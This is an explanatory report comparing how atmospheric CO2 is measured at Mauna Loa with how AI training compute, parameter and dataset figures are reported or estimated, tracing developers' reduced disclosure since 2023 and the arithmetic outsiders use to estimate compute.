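# AI trend data and developers' disclosure: reported, estimated and legally required figures since 2023

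## How carbon dioxide and AI training figures come to be known

AI trend data are dated figures for the amount of arithmetic used to train AI models, the size of the finished models, and the quantity of text they learned from. Researchers plot these figures against release dates and fit a growth rate, which forecasters, journalists and governments use to describe how fast the field is moving. The figures originate in the records of developers, who know which chips they used and for how long. Outsiders know only what developers tell them and what they can work out from that. Since 2023 many leading developers have disclosed much less, so outsiders have had to estimate many of the newest figures.

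Atmospheric carbon dioxide and AI training figures are both rising, people quote both in policy arguments, and private firms drive much of the rise in each. But anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air without asking those firms for anything.

### The Mauna Loa record

Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in March 1958. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) gives his first reading as 313 parts per million (ppm), or 313 molecules of carbon dioxide per million molecules of dry air. Its second author, Ralph Keeling, is Charles's son and now runs the record. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, operates the observatory and has taken its own measurements there since May 1974, according to its *Trends in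 CO2*.

The observatory's site matters as much as its instrument. Tans and Thoning (2008), in *How CO2 is Measured*, explain that it stands at 3,400 metres among miles of bare lava, where the air has usually mixed for days and so represents a very large area. Intake lines carry air down from the top of a 38-metre tower, and a cold trap freezes out the water vapour. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the more of it the dried air contains, the more light is lost passing through. NOAA measured this loss with an infrared analyser until April 2019, when it switched to a laser instrument that times how quickly light fades between mirrors.

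Neither instrument measures directly in parts per million (ppm), so about every two weeks NOAA's staff run five cylinders of air with known carbon dioxide content through the analyser and fit a curve that converts its output into ppm. Once an hour the system measures a reference gas to cancel out short-term drift. Each day it also measures two cylinders whose contents the staff know but treat as unknown, and an incorrect result means the calibration is off. All these measurements ultimately depend on 15 primary cylinders. Roughly every year and a half the laboratory determines their contents from pressure, temperature and volume, which takes two to three months. It estimates that the resulting scale is accurate to 0.10 ppm.

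NOAA then processes the readings to produce the famous curve, which involves a fair amount of human judgement. It wants only "background" air, so it flags hours when the readings vary a lot and hours when the wind is probably bringing up air from the vegetation lower down. In 2014, only 3,323 of 8,760 hours (37.9%) had no flags. The flagged hours stay in the data file, so a sceptic can apply a different rule. When a later check shows that a reference cylinder has drifted, staff recompute the old values.

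NOAA's carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa is trustworthy because other people repeat the measurements. Scripps uses a different analyser at the same site, keeps its own calibration scale and picks its background hours by its own rules. Between 1974 and 2019, its monthly averages differed from NOAA's by 0.07 ppm on average. NOAA also uses a hand-carried pump to fill glass flasks with air on the lava away from the buildings, then analyses them in Colorado. Tans and Thoning conclude from these comparisons that the measurements are generally accurate to better than 0.2 ppm. Elsewhere, NOAA measures at more than 50 stations, and the Scripps CO2 Program has 11 active ones between the Arctic and the South Pole. These measurements don't depend on figures from power companies or energy ministries, and scientists can use the networks to check the emissions that countries report.

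The record depends on public money and very few people. *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide* (Kalau, 2026) lists three breaks in it: several months in 1964 after federal budget cuts, five weeks in 1984 when an eruption cut the power, and a shorter gap after the November 2022 eruption, until a backup analyser started up on nearby Mauna Kea. Morgan and Keeling think that fewer than 30 people in the world make sustained measurements of this kind. They also recall a National Science Foundation manager who demanded two discoveries a year from the record as a condition of continued funding. Eos, a science news magazine, reported that the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have ended the observatory's funding. Congress kept NOAA's funding roughly flat, according to *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026), but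 McKenzie reports that the 2027 request again proposes to eliminate the NOAA office that includes its research laboratories.

The Scripps and NOAA programmes use separate instruments, but Scripps relies on NOAA to run the observatory and take some of its samples, so one budget decision could hurt both. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* recounts that Charles David Keeling wanted two parallel sets of measurements at one site as insurance against trouble at NOAA, but this dependence makes the insurance only partial. Still, if a funding cut stopped the record, the public would see it, and emitters cannot change the record by withholding information.

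### The quantities on an AI chart

A language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text, compares the model's predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Some newer designs, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters on any one piece of text. These models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the smaller number of *active parameters*, and a chart that mixes the two will mislead.

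Developers count training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Dataset size* is the number of tokens in that text, counted once even if training goes over it several times.

*FLOP* stands for floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is comparable to distance travelled, whereas chip makers quote speeds, in FLOP per second. People write these large totals with exponents, so 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power of 25 operations.

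In 2017, researchers at Google described the Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. It had 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens counting repeats. *Estimation*, a methods page from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts the training compute at about 7e18 FLOP.

Counting conventions can change a training compute figure even when there is no uncertainty about the training run itself. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch counts it as two, so figures for the same run can differ by a factor of two. When a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch includes the compute that went into the older model. It records fine-tuning, the later and narrower training of a finished model, in a separate column. Training compute normally covers only the *final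 training run*, which produced the released model, and excludes earlier experiments and abandoned attempts.

Anyone can count the parameters of an *open-weight model*, because the developer has made them available for download. The file contains only their final values, with no record of the training operations or text, so even users of an open model depend on the developer's account for training compute and dataset size. People can use a *closed model* only through the developer's service. They can try to infer something about the three quantities from its answers, price and speed, but they can't observe any of them directly.

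### Who makes the trend lines

A developer's chart made training compute a standard measure of AI progress. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gathered well-known results from 2012 onward and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI's analysts counted the operations when a published paper described the network fully. Otherwise they estimated compute from the number of chips, their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips reached about a third of their top speed. They used both methods for AlexNet, and the two results, both around 5e17 FLOP, differed by about 7%.

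OpenAI's analysts aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three, and they confirmed most of their figures with the researchers who had done the work. They included only models whose makers "gave enough information to estimate the compute used". That condition was easy to meet in 2018, but today it would exclude some of the largest models, including some of OpenAI's.

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers began collecting data on AI models in 2021 and founded the institute after their 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, did well. The table behind that paper grew into the present database, in which Epoch AI now counts more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950.

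Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes how models are added to its database. Staff mark a model as notable if it improved the state of the art on a recognised test, received more than 1,000 citations, is historically important, reached over a million monthly users, or cost more than a million dollars to develop. They search papers, press releases and news, and run an automated search every week. They enter the developer's figure where one exists. Otherwise they estimate it and record their method in the entry's notes. Anyone can download the whole table, including the notes, making it about the closest equivalent in this field to NOAA's hourly data file.

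Two growth rates from this database are often cited. Training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 for notable models, and about 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Both rates are well below the roughly tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI found in 2018 for a shorter period and a much smaller set of models. Epoch defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A model therefore needs a compute figure to qualify, and for a closed model that figure is often Epoch's own estimate. The largest training run Epoch lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's.

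Many readers see these data second-hand, in yearly surveys such as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws its model charts from a copy of Epoch's database taken on 12 February 2026. Its editors warn that the collection is curated by hand and is not a complete count. They also note that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the leading companies stopped reporting them, while training compute, which can be estimated, kept rising. The AI Index takes those compute figures from Epoch, so finding the same growth in the report and on Epoch's site is much weaker confirmation than the agreement between Scripps and NOAA.

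### Four grades of evidence

It helps to sort figures by who observed the quantity and how many assumptions lie between that observation and the published number.

The best grade is *measured by outsiders*. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Scripps measured an average of 432.00 ppm of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and NOAA measured 432.3 ppm, both up 1.8 ppm from the previous May. In AI, the parameter count of an open-weight model belongs in this grade. Anyone with enough disk space can check that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has the 405 billion parameters given in its name.

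The Transformer's parameter count, 213 million, was *reported by the developer*. Epoch checked it by adding up the layers described in the paper and got 210 million. The close match is reassuring, but the same researchers supplied both the description and the total, so the check would catch arithmetic errors but not a false description.

Epoch's training compute figure for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020, is *calculated from reported details*. OpenAI wrote that training the large version took roughly 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. Epoch's staff assumed 16-bit arithmetic, looked up the chip's top speed, and guessed that the chips ran at 30% of it, which gave 8.1e21 FLOP. Had they assumed 50%, the upper end of their usual range, the estimate would have been about 1.4e22 FLOP.

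GPT-4's training compute is the best-known figure *inferred from indirect signs*. Epoch lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. Epoch roughly worked out the hardware and training time from second-hand reports. The arithmetic is much the same as for ImageGPT, but for GPT-4 OpenAI did not supply the inputs. When such reports are missing, Epoch may estimate training compute from a model's scores on standard tests.

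Epoch's own scale instead measures how far off a number might be. Its 90% intervals are a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative", the label on GPT-4. A Speculative entry of 1e25 FLOP therefore has an interval from about 3e23 to 3e26. Each model gets one label, based on the least certain of its compute, parameter and dataset figures, and the charts put a question mark only on the Speculative points. Epoch calls a directly reported figure Confident because there is little room for error in copying it down. That is reasonable, but the label doesn't show whether the developer reported the figure truthfully or counted in the same way as other developers.

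The errors are easier to compare when expressed as time. An error of 0.2 ppm at Mauna Loa equals about six weeks of the current rise in carbon dioxide. Training compute grows 4.4x a year, so an error of a factor of 3 equals about nine months of growth, a factor of 10 about a year and a half, and a factor of 31 more than two years.

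## What developers published before 2023 and what they have withheld since

Until early 2023, developers usually published the size and training compute of their leading language models in their own papers. Many of the older points on an AI chart are therefore reported figures, or need only a short calculation. OpenAI and Google stopped publishing these numbers within two months of each other in the spring of 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also leaves them out of its documents.

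### The papers from GPT-3 to LLaMA

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a family of eight language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens and listed the training compute for each in an appendix, with 3.14e23 FLOP for the largest. It also gave its sources of text and their shares of the training mix. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from a second web collection, Wikipedia and two sets of books. But OpenAI described the books only as "internet-based", and although it named the chip it used, Nvidia's V100, it didn't give the number of chips or the training time.

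Readers can check those numbers against each other. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens imply 3.15e23 operations, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published. Because OpenAI supplied all the inputs, the match shows only that its figures are consistent, but a misprint or an unusual way of counting would have stood out.

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, disclosed more in its December 2021 paper on Gopher. Besides parameters, tokens and compute, the paper gave the number of chips (4,096 of Google's own TPU v3), the running time (920 hours) and the US state where the data centre stood. In March 2022 DeepMind published a paper on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size trained on almost five times as many tokens. The two used about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. DeepMind had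 trained more than 400 smaller models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. It concluded that Gopher, GPT-3 and their contemporaries were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, a finding that could save rivals a lot of money.

Google's paper on PaLM, in April 2022, reported the same details for a model of 540 billion parameters, and added how close the chips had come to their top speed. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, in February 2023, gave no FLOP total, but it reported chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), from which outsiders can calculate the total. It also listed every dataset by name, with its share of the training data.

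Disclosure had already declined for some models. OpenAI never published a paper on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, comparable to its GPT-3 paper. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe GPT-3.5's documentation as scattered across alignment studies, product announcements and web pages.

### What the reports left out from March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long report on its test scores, its limitations and the company's safety work. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers how the model was made in one paragraph, which describes a Transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld figures that AI trend charts plot, such as model size and training compute, along with further details of the architecture, hardware, dataset construction and training method.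 It cited competition and the safety risks of such large models.

OpenAI added that it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not make the withheld details public. In 2024 it responded to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), which records the result, lists data size as "Not disclosed" and cites the paragraph from the GPT-4 report as the reason. All the figures in circulation for GPT-4, including Epoch's for its training compute, are estimates.

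Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, thirteen months after publishing PaLM's figures in full. It withheld the details of PaLM 2's size and architecture, but said that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and used more training compute. PaLM's compute is public, so the largest PaLM 2 model must have used more than about 2.5e24 FLOP. Citing internal documents, CNBC soon reported that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, neither of which appears in Google's report.

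For the first Gemini models, in December 2023, Google gave parameter counts only for the two smallest, which it had built to run on phones. It named the types of chip and said it had used Chinchilla's method to choose the number of training tokens for the largest models, but it did not give the number. In its reports on Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Google added that these were mixture-of-experts models and that it had used several "pods" of chips, each with 4,096 chips for 1.5 and 8,960 for 2.5. It did not say how many pods it used or how long they ran. Google also released the documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing them.

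In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic briefly described its training data as a mix of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors and text it had generated itself. It named Amazon and Google as its cloud providers but did not disclose the parameter count, token count, number of chips or training compute.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Training compute |
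|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | V100, number not given | 3.14e23 FLOP |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 4,096 TPU v3 | 6.31e23 FLOP |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | TPU v3 and v4, number not given | about the same as Gopher |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | about 2.5e24 FLOP |
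| LLaMA (largest) | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2,048 A100 | 1.02 million chip-hours |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| PaLM 2 (largest) | May 2023 | withheld, "smaller" than PaLM | withheld | chip type only | withheld, more than PaLM |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | withheld | withheld | chip type only | withheld |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | withheld | withheld | cloud providers only | withheld |

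OpenAI's later models come with model pages, release notes and "system cards", which deal mostly with safety testing. Afridi and colleagues point out that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one of them. To publish a parameter count for "GPT-5", OpenAI would have to say which model it meant.

### Developers that still report

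Developers of open-weight models cannot hide parameter counts, and several still publish other figures. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 covers two models. One of them, Scout, has 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens using 5 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours. These figures are enough for a decent estimate of Scout's training compute, but Meta used to publish more. The card omits the number of chips, and Meta released no technical report.

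DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed more in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3. It reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours. Some newer models have their size in their names. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B A17B, a 2026 model, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active.

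OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, took about 2.1 million H100-hours. So the company still publishes this kind of figure for some models, but withholds it for the models it sells.

Developers disclose training text much less often. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on an Openness Index, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) charts the results for 14 models. Only K2 Think and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 32B Think earned any points for disclosing the data used in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training). Most of the other twelve are open-weight.

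The fullest disclosures come from companies that sell fairly small models to businesses. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM and Writer were the only ones of 13 developers to state the compute of their final training run and the compute including experiments. They were also the only ones to state what their model cost. IBM put its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trial runs to choose settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. Training compute charts normally cover only the final run, which took a fifth of IBM's money. Writer spent $7–8 million, of which about $6 million went on compute and $1.5 million on research. Two fairly cheap models are too few to show how developers divide the much larger sums behind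 the biggest ones.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual cases can mislead, so researchers have tried to measure the decline across the industry. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large, general-purpose model that others build on.) The group wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its training data, and gave each company one point for every indicator its disclosures about its flagship model met. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle disagreements, and the company can then contest the result.

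| Edition | Developers scored | Who gathered the information | Average out of 100 | Compute indicators | Training data indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | the researchers | 37 | 17% | 20% |
| May 2024 | 14 | the developers | 58 | 51% | 34% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 developers; the researchers for the other 6 | 40 | 26% | 15% on properties, 31% on acquisition |

The method of measuring transparency changed each time, which accounts for a good part of its apparent sharp rise and later collapse.

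In 2023 the researchers searched the web for information that companies had made public. For the second edition they kept the same 100 indicators but asked the developers to submit reports (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached agreed. On average each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points the average would have been about 44, a rise of 7 since 2023 instead of 21. The new information did become public, so the rise was real, but most of it happened because the researchers asked for reports. OpenAI's only new disclosure concerned the detection of machine-generated content, and its score went up by one point.

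Disclosure of compute improved most in 2024, when six companies stated their training compute for the first time. But the index gives credit for disclosing a number even if the number is wrong. Writer reported that it had used 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days would come to 1.8 million chip-hours, twice as many. Half the chips may have been idle or busy with something else, or one of the figures may be a mistake. An estimate built on Writer's figures could be off by a factor of two, depending on which one the estimator picks.

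For 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. Only 9 stayed the same, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 were new. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it deliberately trained for. A few became looser, and a developer that lacks a figure can now earn a point by naming the supplier that has it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers compiled six reports themselves, which could not include anything the companies had kept private.

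In the published scores, the seven companies that filled in their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Secretive companies are less likely to fill in forms, which explains some of the gap. Four of the six (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index and scored poorly. The nine companies that appear in both 2024 and 2025 give a fairer comparison. Their average fell from about 55 to 49, about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. Among them, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

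So the index is weak evidence for a general collapse in openness, but much better evidence that particular companies stopped publishing particular figures, because Wan and colleagues compare the old and new answers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported 1.2 trillion tokens and 6.00e23 FLOP for an earlier model, but gave neither figure for its 2025 one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta went from stating the type and number of its chips to stating the type and total hours.

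Even the low average compute score for 2025, 26%, overstates how much most developers disclosed. IBM and Writer got full marks, and without them the average drops to 12%. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned one compute point out of nine, for saying whose computers they had used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. For training data, only five of the 13 developers gave the size of their dataset (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer). Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models that, by Epoch's estimates, used the most compute. The ranking of those models is partly guesswork, but few people doubt that GPT and Gemini models take far more compute than IBM's Granite.

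### Two other measurements

The AI Index tracks whether developers release their training code, the programs that carry out the training. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came without it and only 4 had open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. This count does not measure compute disclosure, but it shows a wider retreat than the compute data do, because many developers of open-weight models also withhold their training code. Stanford HAI also warns that secrecy weakens comparisons between countries. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cannot fully substantiate this for recent years because the American developers have not reported their figures.

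*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) sorts all 754 models in Epoch's notable list from 2010 to March 2025 into three groups by environmental disclosure. "Direct" disclosure means the developer reported energy use or greenhouse gas emissions. "Indirect" means it published the training compute or released the weights (the trained parameters), so outsiders could estimate the impact. The third group contains models with neither kind of disclosure.

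Direct reporting of energy use or emissions was rare even before 2023. From 2010 to 2018 no developer reported either directly, and only 17% of models allowed an indirect estimate. Disclosure improved from 2019, and the share of models with direct reports peaked at 10% in 2022. That share then fell sharply, and by early 2025 developers were again disclosing no energy or emissions information for most new models. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that commercial models after ChatGPT caused the reversal, which fits the timing, though they do not test it.

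Their "indirect" group is broad. A company that releases its weights but discloses nothing about training counts as partly transparent, because outsiders can measure the energy the model uses to answer questions. That company would provide no data for a chart of training compute, so disclosure of compute is probably worse than their chart suggests. Luccioni works at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and has an interest in openness, but the underlying list is public and others can reclassify its entries.

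The same researchers also weighted disclosure by use, based on published traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the split may be different for ordinary chatbot users.

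Luccioni and colleagues then examined what happens when a company doesn't publish a number the public wants. Many articles state that one ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. The comparison goes back to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI. He said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. Someone combined this with Google's 2009 estimate of the energy used by a search. Of 100 news articles the team read about ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison, and only 5 called for caution or more transparency.

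### Reasons for withholding

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details but did not argue for either. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition. In its answers to the 2025 index, Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that it is protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave the most detailed explanation. It wrote that FLOP and parameter figures could give competitors an idea of its approach, especially alongside a description of the architecture and a summary of the training data, and that "bad actors" could use the combination to work out more.

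The competitive argument has some force, since Chinchilla showed how much a rival can learn from a parameter count and a token count together. But the same example weakens the case for hiding total compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but used about the same compute, so a rival who knew only the total could not have told which design it belonged to. Google's objection is mostly to publishing several figures at once. Releasing training compute alone would reveal much less, though it would still show roughly how much the developer was spending. Wan and colleagues suspect that developers withhold compute partly to hide that spending, since they may see their investment in computing as what sets them apart.

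Luccioni and colleagues reply that other competitive industries manage to be open, and mention food labels and the disclosure of drug side effects. This is a fair point, but those rules apply to every competitor at once. A company that publishes alone gives its competitors information and gets none in return, so the comparison is a better argument for a legal requirement than for blaming individual firms. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM scored 100% on compute while others scored zero, and conclude that the industry's incentives do not determine disclosure and that each company makes a choice. But IBM had less to lose, since its model cost $10 million and its business customers want to know where the training data came from. DeepSeek is a better counterexample, because it competes with the largest developers and still published its chip count, tokens and chip-hours.

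The safety argument is harder to assess because developers have said so little about it. Google cites reverse engineering and, for training data, the danger that attackers could plant harmful text in sources they know it uses. The second risk is concrete, but it applies to lists of sources and hardly at all to token counts. Wan and colleagues observe that Google and Anthropic justify some of their secrecy on security grounds, yet described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point for it. This weakens the safety argument only modestly, because the point required only a general description. A stronger objection is that safety can justify keeping a figure from the public without justifying keeping it from a regulator. OpenAI itself promised in its report to share details with selected outsiders. The EU AI Act also bases its extra duties on training compute,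 which makes it an odd figure to withhold on safety grounds.

Researchers have mostly inferred that lawsuits are one reason developers withhold training data. None of the largest developers has given that reason. Aleph Alpha, a German company, came closest when it told the index in 2024 that it could not share its training data because German copyright law obliged it to delete them after use. Bommasani and colleagues think legal risk explains why disclosure on access to training data fell from 20% to 7% in 2024, when almost everything else improved. Wan and colleagues also think copyright suits discourage openness. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion.

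Meta's record partly supports the view that developers withhold training details because they fear lawsuits. The LLaMA paper named a collection called Books3 among its sources. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint relied on that passage. The Llama 2 paper, released the same month, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources that included nothing from Meta's own products. But it still gave the parameter counts, the number of training tokens (2 trillion) and the chip-hours. Fear of lawsuits can explain why a developer stops naming its sources, but token counts and FLOP totals would be of very little use in a copyright case.

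## Calculating training compute from hardware and training details

When a developer does not disclose a model's training compute but publishes other details, outsiders can often calculate it. They can count the operations that training required from the model's size and the number of training tokens, or estimate them from which chips the developer used and for how long. Epoch AI counts operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

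### Counting the operations

For a Transformer language model, the count comes down to one line:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, so four more. If the developer runs the same text through the model three times, its tokens count three times.

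*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, calculates its figure of 3.14e23 FLOP in an appendix by multiplying 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens. The figure was not measured from chip logs, so applying the same formula repeats OpenAI's calculation and doesn't independently check it. The calculation omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text, because attention typically used less than 10% of the compute in models of that kind. For such models, the formula is accurate to about 10% if the inputs are right.

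For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation should use active parameters instead of total parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes this calculation for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Training on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1e25 FLOP, which is 31 times too high and well above the European Union's 1e25 threshold.

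The formula is easy to apply if the developer has published both numbers, but of little use otherwise. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found training compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 of the 27 closed ones.

### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method has four inputs:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

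Peak speed is the rate on the chip's specification sheet, in FLOP per second. It depends on the number format, because chips do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from one another. When the developer doesn't report utilisation, Epoch AI assumes 30–50% for large runs.

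DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because its developer disclosed enough for both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so counting the operations gives 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining. At the H800's 16-bit peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, those hours could have produced 9.5e24 FLOP, so the chips ran at about 35% of peak, which is within Epoch's range.

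But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in the Epoch article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the H800's 8-bit speed of 1.513e15 FLOP per second, which lowers DeepSeek's utilisation to about 23%. If DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours and the 8-bit format, an outsider assuming 30–50% of the 8-bit speed would have estimated between 4.4e24 and 7.3e24 FLOP, or 1.3 to 2.2 times the figure from counting operations. The estimate would have been this far off even though DeepSeek was unusually open and reported an exact number of hours.

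### GPT-4 from leaked figures

OpenAI published none of the four inputs for GPT-4, so the standard estimate relies on a leak. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of text from the leak, gives a utilisation of 32–36% and a total of about 2.15e25 FLOP.

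The remaining input, the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, is public: 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, 25,000 A100s could do 7.8e18 FLOP per second, or 6.4e25 FLOP over 95 days, and 34% of that is 2.2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 2.1e25 FLOP and says it used the training hardware and duration to calculate it.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Total if the input were different |
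|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | the leak | 20,000 chips: 1.7e25 FLOP |
| Training time | 90–100 days | the leak | 120 days: 2.8e25 FLOP |
| Peak speed | 312 trillion FLOP per second | the chip's specification, assuming 16-bit arithmetic | depends on the number format |
| Utilisation | 32–36% | the leak | 50%: 3.2e25 FLOP |

Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, an error in one changes the total by the same proportion. If the true number of chips was 20% lower than assumed, so was the compute. If the number of days was also 20% lower, the compute was 36% lower. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast of the model, assumed 50% utilisation, an ordinary guess that would have added almost half to the total.

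The leaked inputs may also not all be independent of the total. Dividing 2.15e25 by what 25,000 A100s could do at full speed gives a utilisation of 35% over 90 days and 32% over 100 days, almost exactly the leaked range. Whoever compiled the figures probably worked out the utilisation from the total. If so, multiplying the four numbers can't confirm the total.

The leaked figures could well be right. No better ones have come out, and 25,000 chips is believable for OpenAI in 2022. But people tend to leave out the warning about the source when they reuse the numbers. Epoch AI states in its documentation that its GPT-4 estimate rests on "secondhand reporting". *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), also published by Epoch, refers to the 90 to 100 days it took to train the original GPT-4 without that warning.

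### What Epoch's confidence grades mean

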